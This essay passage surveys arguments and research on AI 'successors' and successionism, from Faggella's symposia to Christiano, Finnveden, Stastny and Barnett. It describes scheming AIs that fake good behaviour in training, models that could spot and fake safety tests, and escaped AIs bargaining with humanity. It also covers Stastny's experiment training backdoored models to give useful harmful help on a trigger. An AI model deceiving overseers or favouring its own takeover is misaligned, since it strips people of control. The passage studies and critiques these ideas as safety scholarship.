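### Permanence, racing and regulation

Faggella argues against keeping humans in charge for good. Every species, he says, either dies out or evolves into something else, so over a long enough period the most intelligent beings will not be human. He sees technology as a faster form of evolution that people may be able to slow and guide but can't stop. According to *Alignment and succession*, he dismisses permanent human control as an "Eternal Hominid Kingdom".

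Faggella is probably right about the long run, but that tells us very little about this century. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, and ours has existed for about 300,000. Someone who accepts that there will be no humans in ten million years can still want humans to be in charge in 2100. In the governance essay, Faggella expected very powerful AI between 2040 and 2060, so the transition he was discussing would come unusually early in the life of a species.

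He sounds much more like a safety advocate than a member of e/acc when he discusses racing. He says that an arms race will happen by default, and that a war in the era of AGI could kill everyone. To prevent this, he proposes a global body that would keep an up-to-date map of possible futures, marking which ones people prefer. It would also set rules for developing AI and check that nobody was secretly breaking them. He wants the planning to work backwards from very distant goals to scenarios 100 to 200 years away, then 20 to 60 years away, and finally to the policies needed now.

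His other remarks on policy are less specific. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports his view that there should be the right amount of regulation. His grid, which he explains in an interview with John Koetsier, is more useful. Koetsier's *After AGI with Dan Faggella* lists three goals (preservation, progression and ascension) and three ways of pursuing them (control, collaboration and openness). The grid separates people's goals for AI from how they want to reach them, so a person can hope for ascension, meaning a posthuman future, and still think it reckless to let everyone build whatever they like.

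Faggella also wants the public to take part. In a conversation with London Futurists, he discussed a "Political Singularity", the moment when people realise that the most important political question is whether humanity should create an AI with godlike powers and, if so, on what conditions.

In the governance essay, Faggella concedes that agreement about which futures are preferable is "probably impossible", although his global body would depend on it. He also concedes that an ungoverned race, and the conflict that came with it, might produce a vastly more capable AI, better able to survive, learn and populate the galaxy. He doesn't recommend such a race, and says it is impossible to tell which paths would lead to more suffering. But anyone who judged a successor mainly by its powers would have to count the chance of a more capable AI in favour of racing.

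Faggella also assumes that people always act in their own interest. If so, it is hard to see why anyone would "gladly prefer" that an AI rule in their place unless they expected to gain from it. He seems to hope they would gain, since he mentions the possibility of maintaining our minds for a long time in "expansive and blissful worlds". This brings him close to the technologists Torres describes, who hope to become digital themselves.

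### Where he parts from successor research

Faggella and successor researchers agree that AI successors could differ enormously, and that people should think about the differences before one takes over. NonZero Newsletter (2026) lists the topics of Faggella's conversation with the journalist Robert Wright, which include both the traits of a worthy successor and "succession scenarios to avoid".

Faggella and researchers working on fallback plans compare possible AI successors for different purposes. Suppose a future under human control would be worth 100, and three possible AI successors would produce futures worth 5, 40 and 150. A researcher with a fallback plan wants humans to keep control, but if they lose it, she wants the second or third successor to be more likely than the first. Faggella wants people to aim for the third. If it turned out that no AI could produce a future worth more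 than 60, her work would be as useful as before, but by his definition no AI would be worth replacing us with.

The third AI is also awkward for the researcher, who might have to explain why she would not aim for it too. She could answer that she doubts anyone can tell a 150 from a 5 in advance, or that a higher total would not justify taking the future away from the people who already live here. Faggella rejects the second answer, at least for a good enough successor, but his worries about arms races suggest that he should take the first seriously.

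Not everyone who discusses worthy successors with Faggella wants to be replaced. The guest in Faggella's *Joe Carlsmith*, another episode of the podcast, works on AI alignment, and the successor named in the episode's title is "A Wiser, AI-Powered Civilization", which could easily include people. The Future of Life Institute, which organised a 2023 open letter asking for a pause in AI development, interviewed Faggella for its own podcast in *Dan Faggella on the Race to AGI* (2024). That episode has separate parts on whether humanity should eventually create AGI and on what a worthy successor is. A podcast invitation is weak evidence that the host and guest agree, whether Faggella is the host or the guest.

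### The symposium in New York

Faggella's gathering in San Francisco took place in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 people came, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). In September 2025 he held another invitation-only symposium, at the New York Academy of Sciences. Sigal Samuel attended and described it the following May in Vox's *The people who want AI to replace humanity*.

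Samuel reports that the attendees included people from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI, and from think tanks that directly shape the American government's AI policy. The attendees knew that many would find their views shocking, so the organisers let her in on the condition that she quote nobody by name except the keynote speakers. This may well have made people more candid, but it also means that readers can't tell whether a given remark came from a senior or a junior researcher, or whether the people from the AI companies agreed with the speakers.

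In his talk, Faggella called it silly to try to keep humanity in its present form. He said his listeners could tie their moral hopes "eternally to 23 chromosomes" or ask "the cosmic questions". He then raised possibilities he called "unpolite, uncouth". Consciousness, he said, may be the rarest and most precious thing in the universe, a flame for which humanity is currently the torch, but humanity may not be the best torch. If AI could carry the flame much further, and produce kinds of bliss and moral value that we can't imagine, he asked, shouldn't we let it? The audience applauded loudly, and a couple of dozen of them later continued the discussion over drinks.

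Faggella's image of the torch doesn't prove that AI should replace us, because one torch can light another without going out. If AIs could spread consciousness through the galaxy, nearly all of the places they reached would have no people in them, and humans could stay on Earth. To argue for replacement, Faggella would have to add that human control would keep the AIs from spreading, or that they could make so much better use of the Earth that we ought to give it up. Comparing humanity to a torch also makes people sound disposable. If each person's life matters, and not only the total amount of experience in the universe, then greater consciousness elsewhere doesn't make up for ending human lives.

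Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, objected during the event. "I want AI to be a tool that allows human flourishing!" he said, and added that there was an option in which AI is "just a tool for us". Faggella called him brave for coming and told him he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you".

Carson's objection is useful because it rejects the choice between a worthy successor and an unworthy one. It depends on people being able to keep very capable AI as a tool, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably, and it would need amending if the tools could suffer. But both problems are reasons to do more work on alignment and on the treatment of AIs, and people can do either without wanting a successor.

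### How many people agree

Samuel says that successionism is "not a fringe view" and is becoming highly influential. As evidence, she notes that people from major AI companies and influential think tanks attended the symposium. But attending doesn't show that they agree with successionism, since Carson and Samuel attended too. Others may have gone out of curiosity, or to meet people at an invitation-only event at the Academy. The AI companies also have thousands of employees, and those who accept an invitation to an event with this title are unlikely to be typical.

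If anything, Faggella's reply to Carson is evidence that the view is rare. He was boasting about an unusual room, and he assumed that in almost any other room in America most people would side with Carson.

Samuel also points to powerful sympathisers of e/acc. Marc Andreessen listed some of its thinkers among his "patron saints". Garry Tan invested in Verdon's company, which is trying to build extremely efficient computers. Sam Altman told Verdon that "you cannot outaccelerate me". This is good evidence that influential people want to go fast but weak evidence that they want to be replaced, and Andreessen and Altman have both spoken against replacement. Samuel is also trying to warn readers. The subtitle of the full article, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity*, calls for "a new humanism" before the successionists win. Her aim is no reason to doubt what she saw, but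 it may have affected how widespread she thought it was.

Other observers mostly describe a small group. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier, whom David A. Price interviewed for a 2025 Wall Street Journal article about the "cheerful apocalyptics", thought that few people held the belief but that they were in positions of great influence. *Alignment and succession* says that successionists "still seem few in number", though with growing influence among the people who matter most to AI development. Kulveit expects discomfort about AI to make successionism attractive, but still calls it a "less common" way of relieving that discomfort than telling oneself that the risk is low, or that it's better if the good guys build AGI first. In November 2026 Teslo, who has talked to many people in the industry about handing over control, had the impression that it was uncommon to actually want AI to replace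 humanity.

According to a summary of the 80,000 Hours interview *Jasmine Sun on what the people building AI really believe*, a "smaller group" of AI builders hold what Sun calls "successionist-lite" views. The term covers both people who are indifferent to whether AIs or humans run things and people who prefer AIs. Indifference is surely more common than enthusiasm, so a count that includes both will be higher than one that covers only enthusiasts like Faggella.

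Andrew Critch, the AI researcher whom *Alignment and succession* credits with naming successionism, has come closest to giving a number for how common these views are. From memory, he estimated that more than 5% of the AI professionals he had talked to about extinction risk argued that human extinction from AI would be morally okay, and that about another 5% argued that it would be good. This is more informative than the word "fringe" because he describes what the people believed and separates acceptance from approval. His estimate also concerns extinction, and accepting that is a much stronger position than accepting AIs being in charge.

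But conversations about extinction are not a random sample. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 AI researchers, or 2%, think human extinction would be acceptable. If half of those 20 discuss the subject with Critch because it interests them, but only a tenth of the other 980 do, he will have talked to 10 people who accept extinction and 98 who don't. The 10 make up about 9% of his conversations, more than four times the true share. Taboo could lower the figure. If half of the 10 kept quiet about their view, he would hear it from only about 5%. Memory could distort the figure further, since people tend to remember someone who said extinction would be fine.

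These impressions are all unreliable for similar reasons. People who write about successionism hear from successionists, who may be least likely to admit their view to those who find it appalling. Some who voice the view may be trying to shock. The anecdotes show that the view exists, that some people in AI companies hold it, and that Faggella can fill a room on either coast to discuss it. But we can't infer from them whether the share who hold it is 1% or 10%, or whether it is rising.

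No published survey appears to have asked a representative sample of AI researchers whether they would welcome humanity's replacement by AI. The closest surveys ask about risk. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of researchers how likely various long-run outcomes of advanced AI were, and its question gave human extinction as an example of an "extremely bad" outcome. Respondents who expected extinction and welcomed it had no obvious way to say so.

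Any such survey would have to ask about control and survival separately. *Alignment and succession* distinguishes "control successionism", the view that humans should not steer the future, from "experiential successionism", the view that a universe with only AIs in it could be as good as ours or better. Many people might accept a mild form of the first, such as letting incorruptible AIs do some of the work of government, but find the second monstrous. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Zvi quotes an Axios report that many people inside Anthropic think humanity should surrender "some decision-making power" to superintelligent AI. Counting them on Faggella's side would make successionism look far more popular than it is. The survey would also have to be anonymous and ask whether people would welcome replacement now or only after much longer reflection.

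Even an accurate estimate of how many people hold such views would not show how much power they have. Sun argues that very few people have the technical ability to build the most advanced AI, so their personal beliefs could shape decisions for everyone else. A single successionist in charge of a leading company's training runs would have more influence than several hundred who write code for advertising.

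## Research on making unaligned AI morally valuable

Faggella wants people to aim for a worthy successor, whereas successor researchers mostly ask what people could still salvage if an AI took control against their wishes. Few people have published on this question, and their work ranges from an essay about simulated aliens to an experiment in teaching language models to give useless advice on making bombs. If this work had much in common with successionism, we would expect these researchers to show little enthusiasm for human control.

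### Christiano's plan B

Later authors keep returning to Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *When is unaligned AI morally valuable?* Christiano has spent much of his career trying to make AI do what people want. He ran OpenAI's team for aligning language models before moving to the Alignment Research Center (Filan, 2021).

The essay begins with a future in which AIs have spread through the universe and achieved their goals. This could be good because the AIs were aligned, so people got what they wanted, or because the AIs' own goals were worth achieving. Christiano calls the second possibility "a plausible plan B". If forced to guess, he would say that it recovers 25% of the expected value we lose by building unaligned AI, but he thinks further reflection could lower that figure to 0% or raise it above 90%.

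An average of 25% could mean that nearly every unaligned AI would produce a future about a quarter as good as an aligned AI would. It could also mean that a quarter of unaligned AIs would do just as well as an aligned one and the rest would produce nothing of value. Choosing between unaligned AIs would matter a great deal in the second case but very little in the first.

Christiano's definition of a good successor is demanding. He counts an AI as one if he would rather give it control of the world than accept a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction and a 90% chance of aligned AI. If an aligned AI's future is worth 100 and extinction is worth 0, the gamble is worth 90, so a good successor's future must be worth more than 90. An AI whose future was worth 25 would be far better than extinction but would fall well short of the definition.

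Extinction might not be the worst outcome, however. One reader pointed out that if valuable alien life could arise in the part of the universe we might otherwise reach, a morally worthless AI that expanded across it would be much worse than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because the war would leave those galaxies free for that life.

Christiano mostly considers what a successor would do with other stars and says little about what would happen to people on Earth. An AI could therefore look like a good successor in his essay without any assurance that it would spare us. This is a reasonable way to narrow a philosophical question, but a hurried reader could easily miss that he has narrowed it.

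He clearly prefers that humans keep control. He says that aligned AI is by far the most likely way to reach a good outcome, and that we should try to avoid handing the universe to any unaligned AI, even one that is probably good. His main reason is option value. People with an aligned AI can keep thinking about what makes life worth living, and can still create a successor later if they decide they should. Once they hand over control, they can't change their minds. One reader asked why an unaligned AI would have less option value, since it could also stop and think. It could, but it would then choose whatever looked best to it, and we would have no further say.

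He also rejects the idea that we should be happy for our AI descendants whatever they choose to do. People who find this attractive usually agree that a paperclip maximiser would be a bad heir, but they don't expect a real AI to want anything so dull. Barnett, too, treats the paperclip maximiser as a stereotype in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*. Christiano thinks their optimism comes from comparing AIs to children, and that comparing them to corporations would be just as accurate. Instead of our children making strange art among the stars, we might get an automated PepsiCo pursuing a strange version of profit. He says this might be valuable, but it certainly isn't obvious. He adds that neither comparison is remotely accurate and that a slogan can't settle the matter.

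He feared that misplaced sympathy would make this harder to see. Developers will be able to train AIs to seem sympathetic, so the automated PepsiCo might be better than humans at seeming human, and anyone who doubted it would look like a moral monster. He acknowledged that people can also be terrible to creatures that deserve their sympathy. He proposed studying what the AIs are actually like and treating them compassionately while we remain unsure.

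Christiano himself raised something close to the moral hazard charge. He admitted that the topic scared him a little, since people might take it as permission "to hope for the best without any real justification". He reasoned that humanity gets to build AI only once, so nobody could learn from having hoped too much. He also rejected the idea that greater intelligence implies greater moral value, which is roughly the premise Davis needs to defend the bootloader.

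### Handing the keys to a simulated civilisation

Christiano also disagrees with alignment researchers who think no unaligned AI could be a good successor, a view that one convincing example would refute.

He starts with the golden rule. He wants to help people in extreme poverty although they can do little for him in return, largely because he would want their help if the situation were reversed. He feels much the same about aliens, and would be uneasy if the people of Earth cheated the people of Alpha Centauri. An unaligned AI might resemble an alien civilisation, with the difference that we got here first and can decide whether it ever exists. If alignment turned out to be very difficult, a "good cosmic citizen" might hand over control instead of gambling on extinction. Christiano would find this extremely compelling if the AI came from the same range of possible civilisations as we do.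 Real AIs almost certainly don't, so he imagines some that might:

1. We run a simulation of Earth, restarting it as often as necessary, until evolution produces a civilisation with human-level intelligence.
2. We wait until that civilisation is slightly less mature than our own.
3. We show its members the real world and give them control of it.

These beings would be unaligned AIs, since they would exist only in computers and nobody would have designed them to serve us. Christiano supposes they might run about a thousand times faster than we do. They wouldn't have to fear ecological disaster, and they should find it easier to align any AI they built, because it wouldn't think much faster than they did.

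If every civilisation in the universe did this, each would give up its own world and gain another through someone else's simulation. Christiano thinks that all of them would do better with this shuffle than by accepting a 10% risk of extinction. But selfish civilisations would keep their own worlds and gain extra ones from the generous. We would therefore need to test the simulated beings first, and release them only if they would hand over control to a civilisation that passed the same test. If only a tenth of civilisations were willing to do so, we would have to run about ten simulations to find one.

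The argument also appeals to self-interest. If simulations of this type are common, we may be in one ourselves, being tested for generosity. In that case, being generous is how we get out. Christiano says this should persuade even a causal decision theorist, who considers only an action's effects. But he notes that the argument depends on how accurately the simulators can judge intentions, and on whether a civilisation could appear nice and then go back on the deal.

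One reader doubted that anyone could judge an alien society's intentions, and thought doing so might be about as hard as alignment. Christiano replied that people able to rerun evolution could test the aliens in a huge range of conditions and probably recruit some of them to explain the rest. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because a civilisation that suspects it is being tested has a strong reason to behave well until it is given control, which is what alignment researchers fear from AI. If simulated animals can feel, rerunning evolution might also be monstrous, because they would starve and eat one another for hundreds of millions of years.

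Christiano uses the scheme to show that an AI can be unaligned without being a bad successor. He doesn't propose carrying it out, and calls it "completely insane" and a hideously intractable way to make an AI. The argument is fairly convincing for anyone who would trust a civilisation much like ours, but it applies much less to AIs that companies train on text from the internet.

### Is a good unaligned AI just an aligned one?

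In the discussion that followed, the computer scientist Wei Dai divided good successors into two kinds. A directly good successor does things we value with the part of the universe it controls. An indirectly good successor may not do this, but by giving it control we somehow bring it about that an aligned AI gains control of a distant region. In Christiano's shuffle, for example, the strangers who take over Earth might spend their time on things we don't value, while people with our tastes flourish elsewhere.

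Christiano thought the distinction made sense, though complications in decision theory made it less clear, and he was weakly inclined to care more about the indirect kind. His interest in successors was therefore rather different from that of Sutton and Faggella, who want minds that will do great things here and do not defend replacement as a bargain with distant civilisations.

Another reader thought the subject was confused, arguing that if we would be glad to see an AI take over, its values must be close enough to ours for it to count as aligned. Someone else replied that Christiano uses "aligned" narrowly, to mean that an AI is trying to do what its user wants. The first reader accepted that this cleared up the confusion, but still thought an AI's moral worth depends on what it does. Christiano could agree with that, and the rest of the dispute is about terminology.

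A third reader objected, more damagingly, that human values are complex and fragile, so a good successor could come only from a process that roughly copies them, such as rerunning evolution or an attempt at alignment that almost worked. If so, plan B would depend heavily on plan A. Christiano thinks finding good successors is a separate problem, which might turn out to be much easier than alignment or much harder. He argued that very few people had worked on it and that, unlike most of ethics, it can't wait until after we build powerful AI, so it was his best guess for "the highest impact question in moral philosophy right now". Another commenter was surprised, having assumed that Christiano considered no work in moral philosophy a high priority. Christiano replied that this made it easier for any one question to top the list.

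### Which traits to encourage

If human values are too complex to copy reliably, researchers might do better to look for simpler traits. Lukas Finnveden listed several in Forethought's *Project Ideas* (2024) as backups in case people fail both to align AI and to stop one another from giving it power.

Spite is the clearest case. An AI that wants only paperclips might kill people because they are in its way, but a spiteful one would want to thwart them, and might keep them alive to do so. Sadism in humans shows that such preferences can arise without anyone intending them. Finnveden suspects that they are more likely in AIs that learn only from zero-sum games, where one player can gain only if another loses.

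He would also like a misaligned AI, however strange its goals, to have diminishing returns to resources, so that each additional galaxy matters less to it than the last. Suppose an escaped AI can either go to war with humanity, with a 50% chance of winning everything and a 50% chance of getting nothing, or accept a treaty that guarantees it 30% of all resources. If it values every galaxy equally, and winning everything is worth 100 to it, then war is worth 50 and the treaty 30, so it fights. If the value it places on resources instead rises with their square root, war is still worth 50 but the treaty is worth about 55, so it signs.

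Two of the other traits matter mainly if the universe contains many other civilisations:

- **A cooperative decision theory.** An AI that uses evidential decision theory treats its own choices as evidence about what similar minds elsewhere will choose. If it compromises with the values of distant civilisations, it has reason to expect that some of them are compromising with its values, even though neither side can affect the other. Researchers call this evidential cooperation in large worlds. An AI that uses causal decision theory has no such reason to compromise.
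- **Porous values.** The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested giving an AI values that distant civilisations could satisfy very easily, which would make it cheap for them to trade with it.

People who doubt that we can trade with civilisations we will never meet will see little point in these two, but the case against spite doesn't depend on them.

Finnveden also hopes that a misaligned AI might care a little about humans getting what they themselves want. It could then give us a small utopia in our solar system, which is a negligible fraction of the accessible universe. He thinks an AI could use few resources to watch us and ensure we never competed with it. We would be alive and perhaps happy, but no longer in charge. This part of his plan is more about surviving a takeover than about whether the successor is morally valuable.

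The wording "by their own lights" matters because a little concern for humans could be worse than none if it were concern for the wrong thing. In the discussion of Christiano's essay, one reader imagined an AI that cared only about preserving the human species, and concluded that its most efficient method would be to keep people unconscious in self-sustaining containers across the universe.

Finnveden is sceptical about giving AIs a large share of human values. He can't see how people could do this without also being able to make an AI corrigible, meaning that it lets people correct it or switch it off. But corrigibility may be unnatural for a very capable agent, whereas a lack of spite might be common under some kinds of training. He therefore proposes studying how data, prompts and training methods shape a model's "personality", to find which traits are easiest to influence.

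The results would be difficult to check. Developers could train a model to behave kindly in situations they can show it, but not in the one that matters, where humans have lost control. The kindness might be superficial. As a last resort, he suggests training several models under different conditions and deploying the one that does best in tests. He calls this a "hail-mary effort" because the models might realise what the tests were for and fake their answers.

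On human control, Finnveden says that all these schemes "would be significantly worse" than building AI that is aligned and corrigible.

Chi Nguyen, who published an overlapping list in early 2024, is less enthusiastic about human control. She doubts that the future would necessarily be great if some humans controlled the most powerful AI. She argues that the wisest and most moral people don't usually end up in power, and that humanity has a poor record of avoiding needless harm, such as factory farming. She says her approach can be seen as trying many "dumb interventions" to give AI desirable features, in the hope that one works. Doing what people intend is just one of those features.

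Nguyen's best guess, which she describes as very unstable, is that influencing futures in which humans keep control matters more than influencing futures in which they lose it, although that remark alone makes human control sound optional. She would most favour measures that make humanity wiser while it remains in control of AI. She isn't sure whether making an AI wiser would help or harm if it had already escaped.

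Much of Nguyen's list concerns how well an AI would get on with others. She would like AIs to be less "fussy", meaning that their preferences are easier to satisfy. She also warns about near misses, in which an attempt to make AI safe almost works and leaves it more dangerous than if nobody had tried. For example, developers might build an obedient AI with an excellent grasp of human values, and someone might mean to tell it never to do anything that humanity would disapprove of, but type "approve" instead. The AI would then use its understanding of human values to violate them, whereas a paperclip maximiser would merely be indifferent to them. Nguyen thinks training would probably reveal such an obvious error, but she wants researchers to check which safety techniques carry similar risks. The same question applies to backup plans, since they also involve partial success at shaping what an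 AI wants.

### Training a model to fail less severely

If developers can make an AI less spiteful, why can't they simply align it? Julian Stastny tried to answer this with an experiment. He worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, which tries to prevent futures containing enormous suffering, and presented the results in a talk at the research organisation FAR.AI. Stastny (2025), in *Plan B*, gave four reasons why partial influence might be possible:

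1. A scheming AI might behave well in training so that it can pursue some other goal later. Almost any long-term goal would give it this motive, so training may leave the details of the goal loose enough to change.
2. The parts of the model that fake good behaviour probably overlap with the parts that plan bad behaviour. Training that changes one may change the other.
3. Some goals are compatible. An AI that wants paperclips and a person who wants red things could both be content with red paperclips.
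4. Lying about everything is risky when researchers are looking for lies. An AI might hide only some of its goals and leave the others open to correction.

His first test was deliberately silly. He trained GPT-3.5 to say "MEOW MEOW MEOW" in capitals whenever the prompt contained a trigger, then trained it to answer ordinary requests, without the trigger, in lowercase. When he brought the trigger back, some versions of the model no longer produced the phrase, but others still did, now often in lowercase. In those versions, the second round of training had changed the misbehavior without stopping it. Stastny pointed out that nobody cares "whether the AIs kill us in lowercase or uppercase", so he moved on to something more useful.

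In the main experiment, he first trained models to give useful help with harmful requests, such as how to make a bomb, when they saw a trigger, and to refuse when they didn't. In the second stage, which never included the trigger, he trained them to prefer refusal to useless help, and useless help to useful help. He also rewarded good answers to harmless questions so that the models wouldn't become useless at everything. Each stage used about 3,000 to 5,000 examples.

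Stastny then restored the trigger and had another language model score how useful the answers would be to someone planning harm. He tested three fairly small models, Llama 3 8B, Mistral Small and Qwen 2.5 32B. After the first stage, their answers scored around 7.5 out of 10. Ordinary safety training, which taught the models only to refuse, barely changed that score. His method produced far fewer of the most harmful answers, although some remained. It also worked against some jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules.

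The new training might have worked only by confusing the models. To check this, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt suggested a comparison in which the second-best answer was a refusal in German instead of useless help. This weakened the effect of the trigger, apparently because the German sentences were unexpected. When Stastny replaced his stock refusals with more natural ones, his own method still did better. The German refusals mostly made the models refuse more often, while Stastny's training mostly made their advice worse.

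Models trained with this method complied with harmful requests slightly more often, though almost never in a useful way. Stastny said that an AI company should test the method thoroughly before adopting it.

Stastny's explanation for the main result is that the first stage had firmly trained the models not to refuse when they saw the trigger, but hadn't trained them to give good advice. The second stage could therefore change the advice without having to undo the training against refusing. An audience member objected that this was simply an alignment technique, since a better version would remove every harmful answer. Stastny was sympathetic, and said the result might be a sign that more ambitious alignment is possible, or might show that backup plans can work where alignment fails.

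The experiment supports a modest version of the second reading. It shows that training can soften a bad behaviour it can't remove, at least when someone has planted the behaviour and the model is indifferent to the details. An AI that had developed its own goals might care a great deal about them. Stastny expected that the models would come to care how harmful their answers were if someone kept retraining them to be harmful after each round of his training, and that his method would then stop working. He also didn't test spite or decision theory, the traits that motivated the project, and he was very uncertain which traits people should want in a misaligned AI.

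Stastny didn't discuss whether AI should ever rule, but his training always ranked refusal above useless help, and he described backup plans as a safeguard in case people can't fully align their models.

### Successors as insurance against extinction

In *Human Extinction and AI*, the philosophers Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) are concerned mainly with slow disasters, such as climate change or a succession of incurable viruses. They believe that humans collectively have absolute intrinsic value and that we should prevent their extinction. If that became impossible, they would want artificial successors to carry on as much of that value as possible.

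Lavazza and Vilaça borrow their model from Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*, in which a robot studies a sick girl so that it can take her place if she dies. Real successors might learn a person's memories, manners and tastes. Lavazza and Vilaça would leave out antisocial tendencies and, since people would probably disagree about which traits to pass on, let a machine-learning system help choose. They accept that the robots might not be conscious. Even so, they say, robots that behaved morally would preserve part of the value of the human world, and might one day restore the rest by restarting life from chemicals and guiding its evolution towards beings like us.

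In *AI Successors Worth Creating?*, the philosopher Alexandre Erler (2024) calls the proposal an insurance policy and evaluates it as one. He first worries that it accepts extinction too quickly, and that the money and effort might do more good if spent on preventing the disaster, including through AI safety work. But he grants that having no plan at all for the worst case would be irresponsible.

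Erler's second objection is that the policy might fail if AI itself is the threat. A rogue superintelligence could stop people from creating successors, or take over the computers that the successors ran on. Lavazza and Vilaça had anticipated this objection, arguing that a large enough network of successors might defeat the superintelligence. But people could rely on such a network only if they had already learned to make powerful AI safe, and Erler points out that they could then presumably use safe AI to save humanity as well.

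Lavazza and Vilaça had also suggested that a superintelligence that destroyed us might count as a "super-successor", because humans would have created and educated it. They compare it to Cain, who killed his brother but had both good and bad descendants. Erler thinks such an AI is unlikely to be a good successor. In the standard scenarios, the AI is a tool that pursues a goal in a perverse way, for example by giving everyone cancer to find a cure faster. Nobody would have designed it with the qualities Lavazza and Vilaça want in an heir. Erler is surely right that having human makers isn't enough, since the automated PepsiCo would have them too.

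Erler's last objection concerns consciousness. He thinks few of us would want extra years of life as an unconscious sleepwalker, even if we wrote novels or played the piano brilliantly, and a planet of unconscious robots writing books that nobody would consciously read seems no better to him. He concludes that the argument is much stronger as a case for conscious successors. If people could survive by becoming such beings, humanity might disappear without any individual dying, which he calls a "benign" form of extinction. He adds that trying to create conscious AI also has ethical pitfalls.

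Lavazza and Vilaça's position on keeping humans around is mostly clear, but one passage is awkward. They write that if we could make machines conscious, we could think of undertaking a major project of replacement to achieve a more just and less violent society. They call this totally unattainable today, then turn to the "different case" in which humanity is clearly at risk of extinction. A better society is a strange thing to mention in an argument for insurance. Insurance is meant to cover a possible loss, and someone who dwells on how much better the replacement would be might seem to want the loss.

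Lavazza and Vilaça's (2024) reply to Erler, *That's Why is Worth Continuing to Think About Our Successors*, is more careful. They still believe that successors would be worth creating, but they don't advocate creating them to speed up our extinction on the grounds that we are imperfect. They agree that trying to avoid extinction is compatible with their approach, and call their position a "third way".

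## Does valuing an AI successor commit one to welcoming replacement?

Lavazza and Vilaça want people to create AI successors but don't want to hurry humanity's end. A successionist could call this inconsistent, arguing that if AIs would make a more valuable future than we would, it is mere sentimentality not to welcome them. If that argument is right, successor research logically supports successionism, even though most of the researchers want humans to keep control.

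The argument for replacement runs like this:

1. The worth of a being's life doesn't depend on its species, or on whether its mind runs on neurons or silicon.
2. With the same resources, AIs could live better lives than humans do, or many more good ones.
3. We should bring about as much value as we can.
4. Therefore, we should let those AIs replace us.

The conclusion doesn't yet follow because the AIs might live alongside us, as with Faggella's image of the torch. A successionist also has to claim that whatever humans use would do more good if the AIs had it. With that premise added, the argument is valid, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise.

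Successor researchers usually accept premise 1. They don't need premise 2, since their main task is to compare AIs with one another. They also don't need premise 3, which is the core of impartial consequentialism, the view that we should judge acts by the total value of their results, whoever enjoys it. For example, a woman can believe that her neighbour would get more out of her garden than she does without concluding that he may have it.

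### An academic case for extinction

In his 2017 paper *In Defense of Artificial Replacement*, the philosopher Derek Shiller reaches the conclusion from a milder principle than premise 3. He says that if we can make future generations much better off while giving up comparatively little ourselves, we should do so, even if this changes who those generations are.

Shiller supports this with the example of climate change. A large policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the people who suffer most from our pollution would never have existed under a cleaner policy. If their lives are worth living, we haven't made any of them worse off. Most of us still think it would be wrong to pollute for our own gain, so we must have a reason to avoid a worse future even when it makes no one worse off. Shiller argues that we should then have a matching reason to bring about a better one.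 He adds that nearly every big policy does some harm in the distant future, so if only harms counted, we could hardly do anything.

He then assumes that we will be able to build conscious minds with whatever traits we choose, and could fairly easily leave out cruelty, hopeless desires and ageing. In his view, spending land, energy and effort on such creatures would produce more wellbeing than spending them on people. He concludes that once we can build them, "we should engineer the extinction of the human race". In a footnote, he says it is about as plausible that we should also replace all other animal life on Earth, because wild animals suffer so much.

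Shiller rules out force and suicide as means to human extinction. People would have artificial children instead of biological ones, or each generation would be smaller than the last. The final humans would have their artificial progeny for company. He says dying out this way would be the good and decent thing for our species to do, but he doesn't say that anyone must take part.

He also answers the view that struggle and imperfection give life its depth. We could build in whatever amount of imperfection is best, he argues, and it would be a strange coincidence if humans already had exactly that amount. He points out that nobody teaches children to be bad with money so that their eventual financial stability will mean more.

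The weak point in Shiller's argument is the phrase "comparatively low cost to ourselves". Most people want there to be human descendants. If frustrating that wish counts as a cost, it falls on nearly everyone alive, so Shiller has to treat the wish as a bias that we should set aside. His argument also assumes that people can design AI minds as they please, which amounts to solving technical alignment, so it offers no reassurance about an AI that escapes because alignment failed.

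### What alignment is worth on three moral outlooks

Matthew Barnett's 2024 analysis is about AIs closer to those that companies might build, and he draws his conclusions more carefully. He asks how much alignment matters to a total utilitarian, who wants the greatest possible sum of wellbeing or satisfied preferences. He concludes that alignment may be roughly neutral on this view, because AIs would presumably satisfy their own preferences whether or not these matched ours, and a total utilitarian doesn't care whose preferences are satisfied.

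Alignment would matter more if it led to a future with more conscious beings. Some humans want to fill the universe with happy minds, so AIs that shared human values might want to as well. Barnett thinks this effect is weak, because few people are total utilitarians. Most would rather keep a wilderness natural than cover it with data centres full of happy AIs, and when humans do create large numbers of conscious creatures, they usually raise them for food.

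He also distinguishes an AI takeover from an asteroid strike. An asteroid might leave the universe empty, whereas an AI that killed us would probably build its own civilisation. So a total utilitarian can't assume that preventing extinction by AI is as important as preventing other kinds of extinction, and might even prefer the AIs if they turned resources into wellbeing more efficiently.

Barnett reaches much firmer conclusions about alignment on the other two outlooks he considers:

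| Moral outlook | Value of aligning AI | Value of delaying AI |
|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Unclear, perhaps about neutral | Unclear |
| Preserving the human species for its own sake | Clearly good | Clearly good if AI poses more than a negligible risk to the species |
| Caring about people alive now or soon | Clearly good | Probably bad if the chance of extinction is below about 1 in 3 |

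The figure of 1 in 3 comes from models by the economist Chad Jones. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to a person's wellbeing, AI could make people so rich that they should accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value faster than that, they should be far more cautious, unless AI also helps them live much longer. So someone who cares only about people alive today has a strong reason to want AI aligned, but might still accept an alarming risk to get it soon.

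Barnett finds total utilitarianism and concern for present people the most compelling of the three. He supports alignment work but generally not a pause. He thinks human extinction would be very bad, mainly because everyone alive would die, but not far worse than the same people dying of old age over several decades. He accepts much of the argument for replacement but avoids its conclusion by giving living people more weight than total utilitarianism does.

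### Is there room for both?

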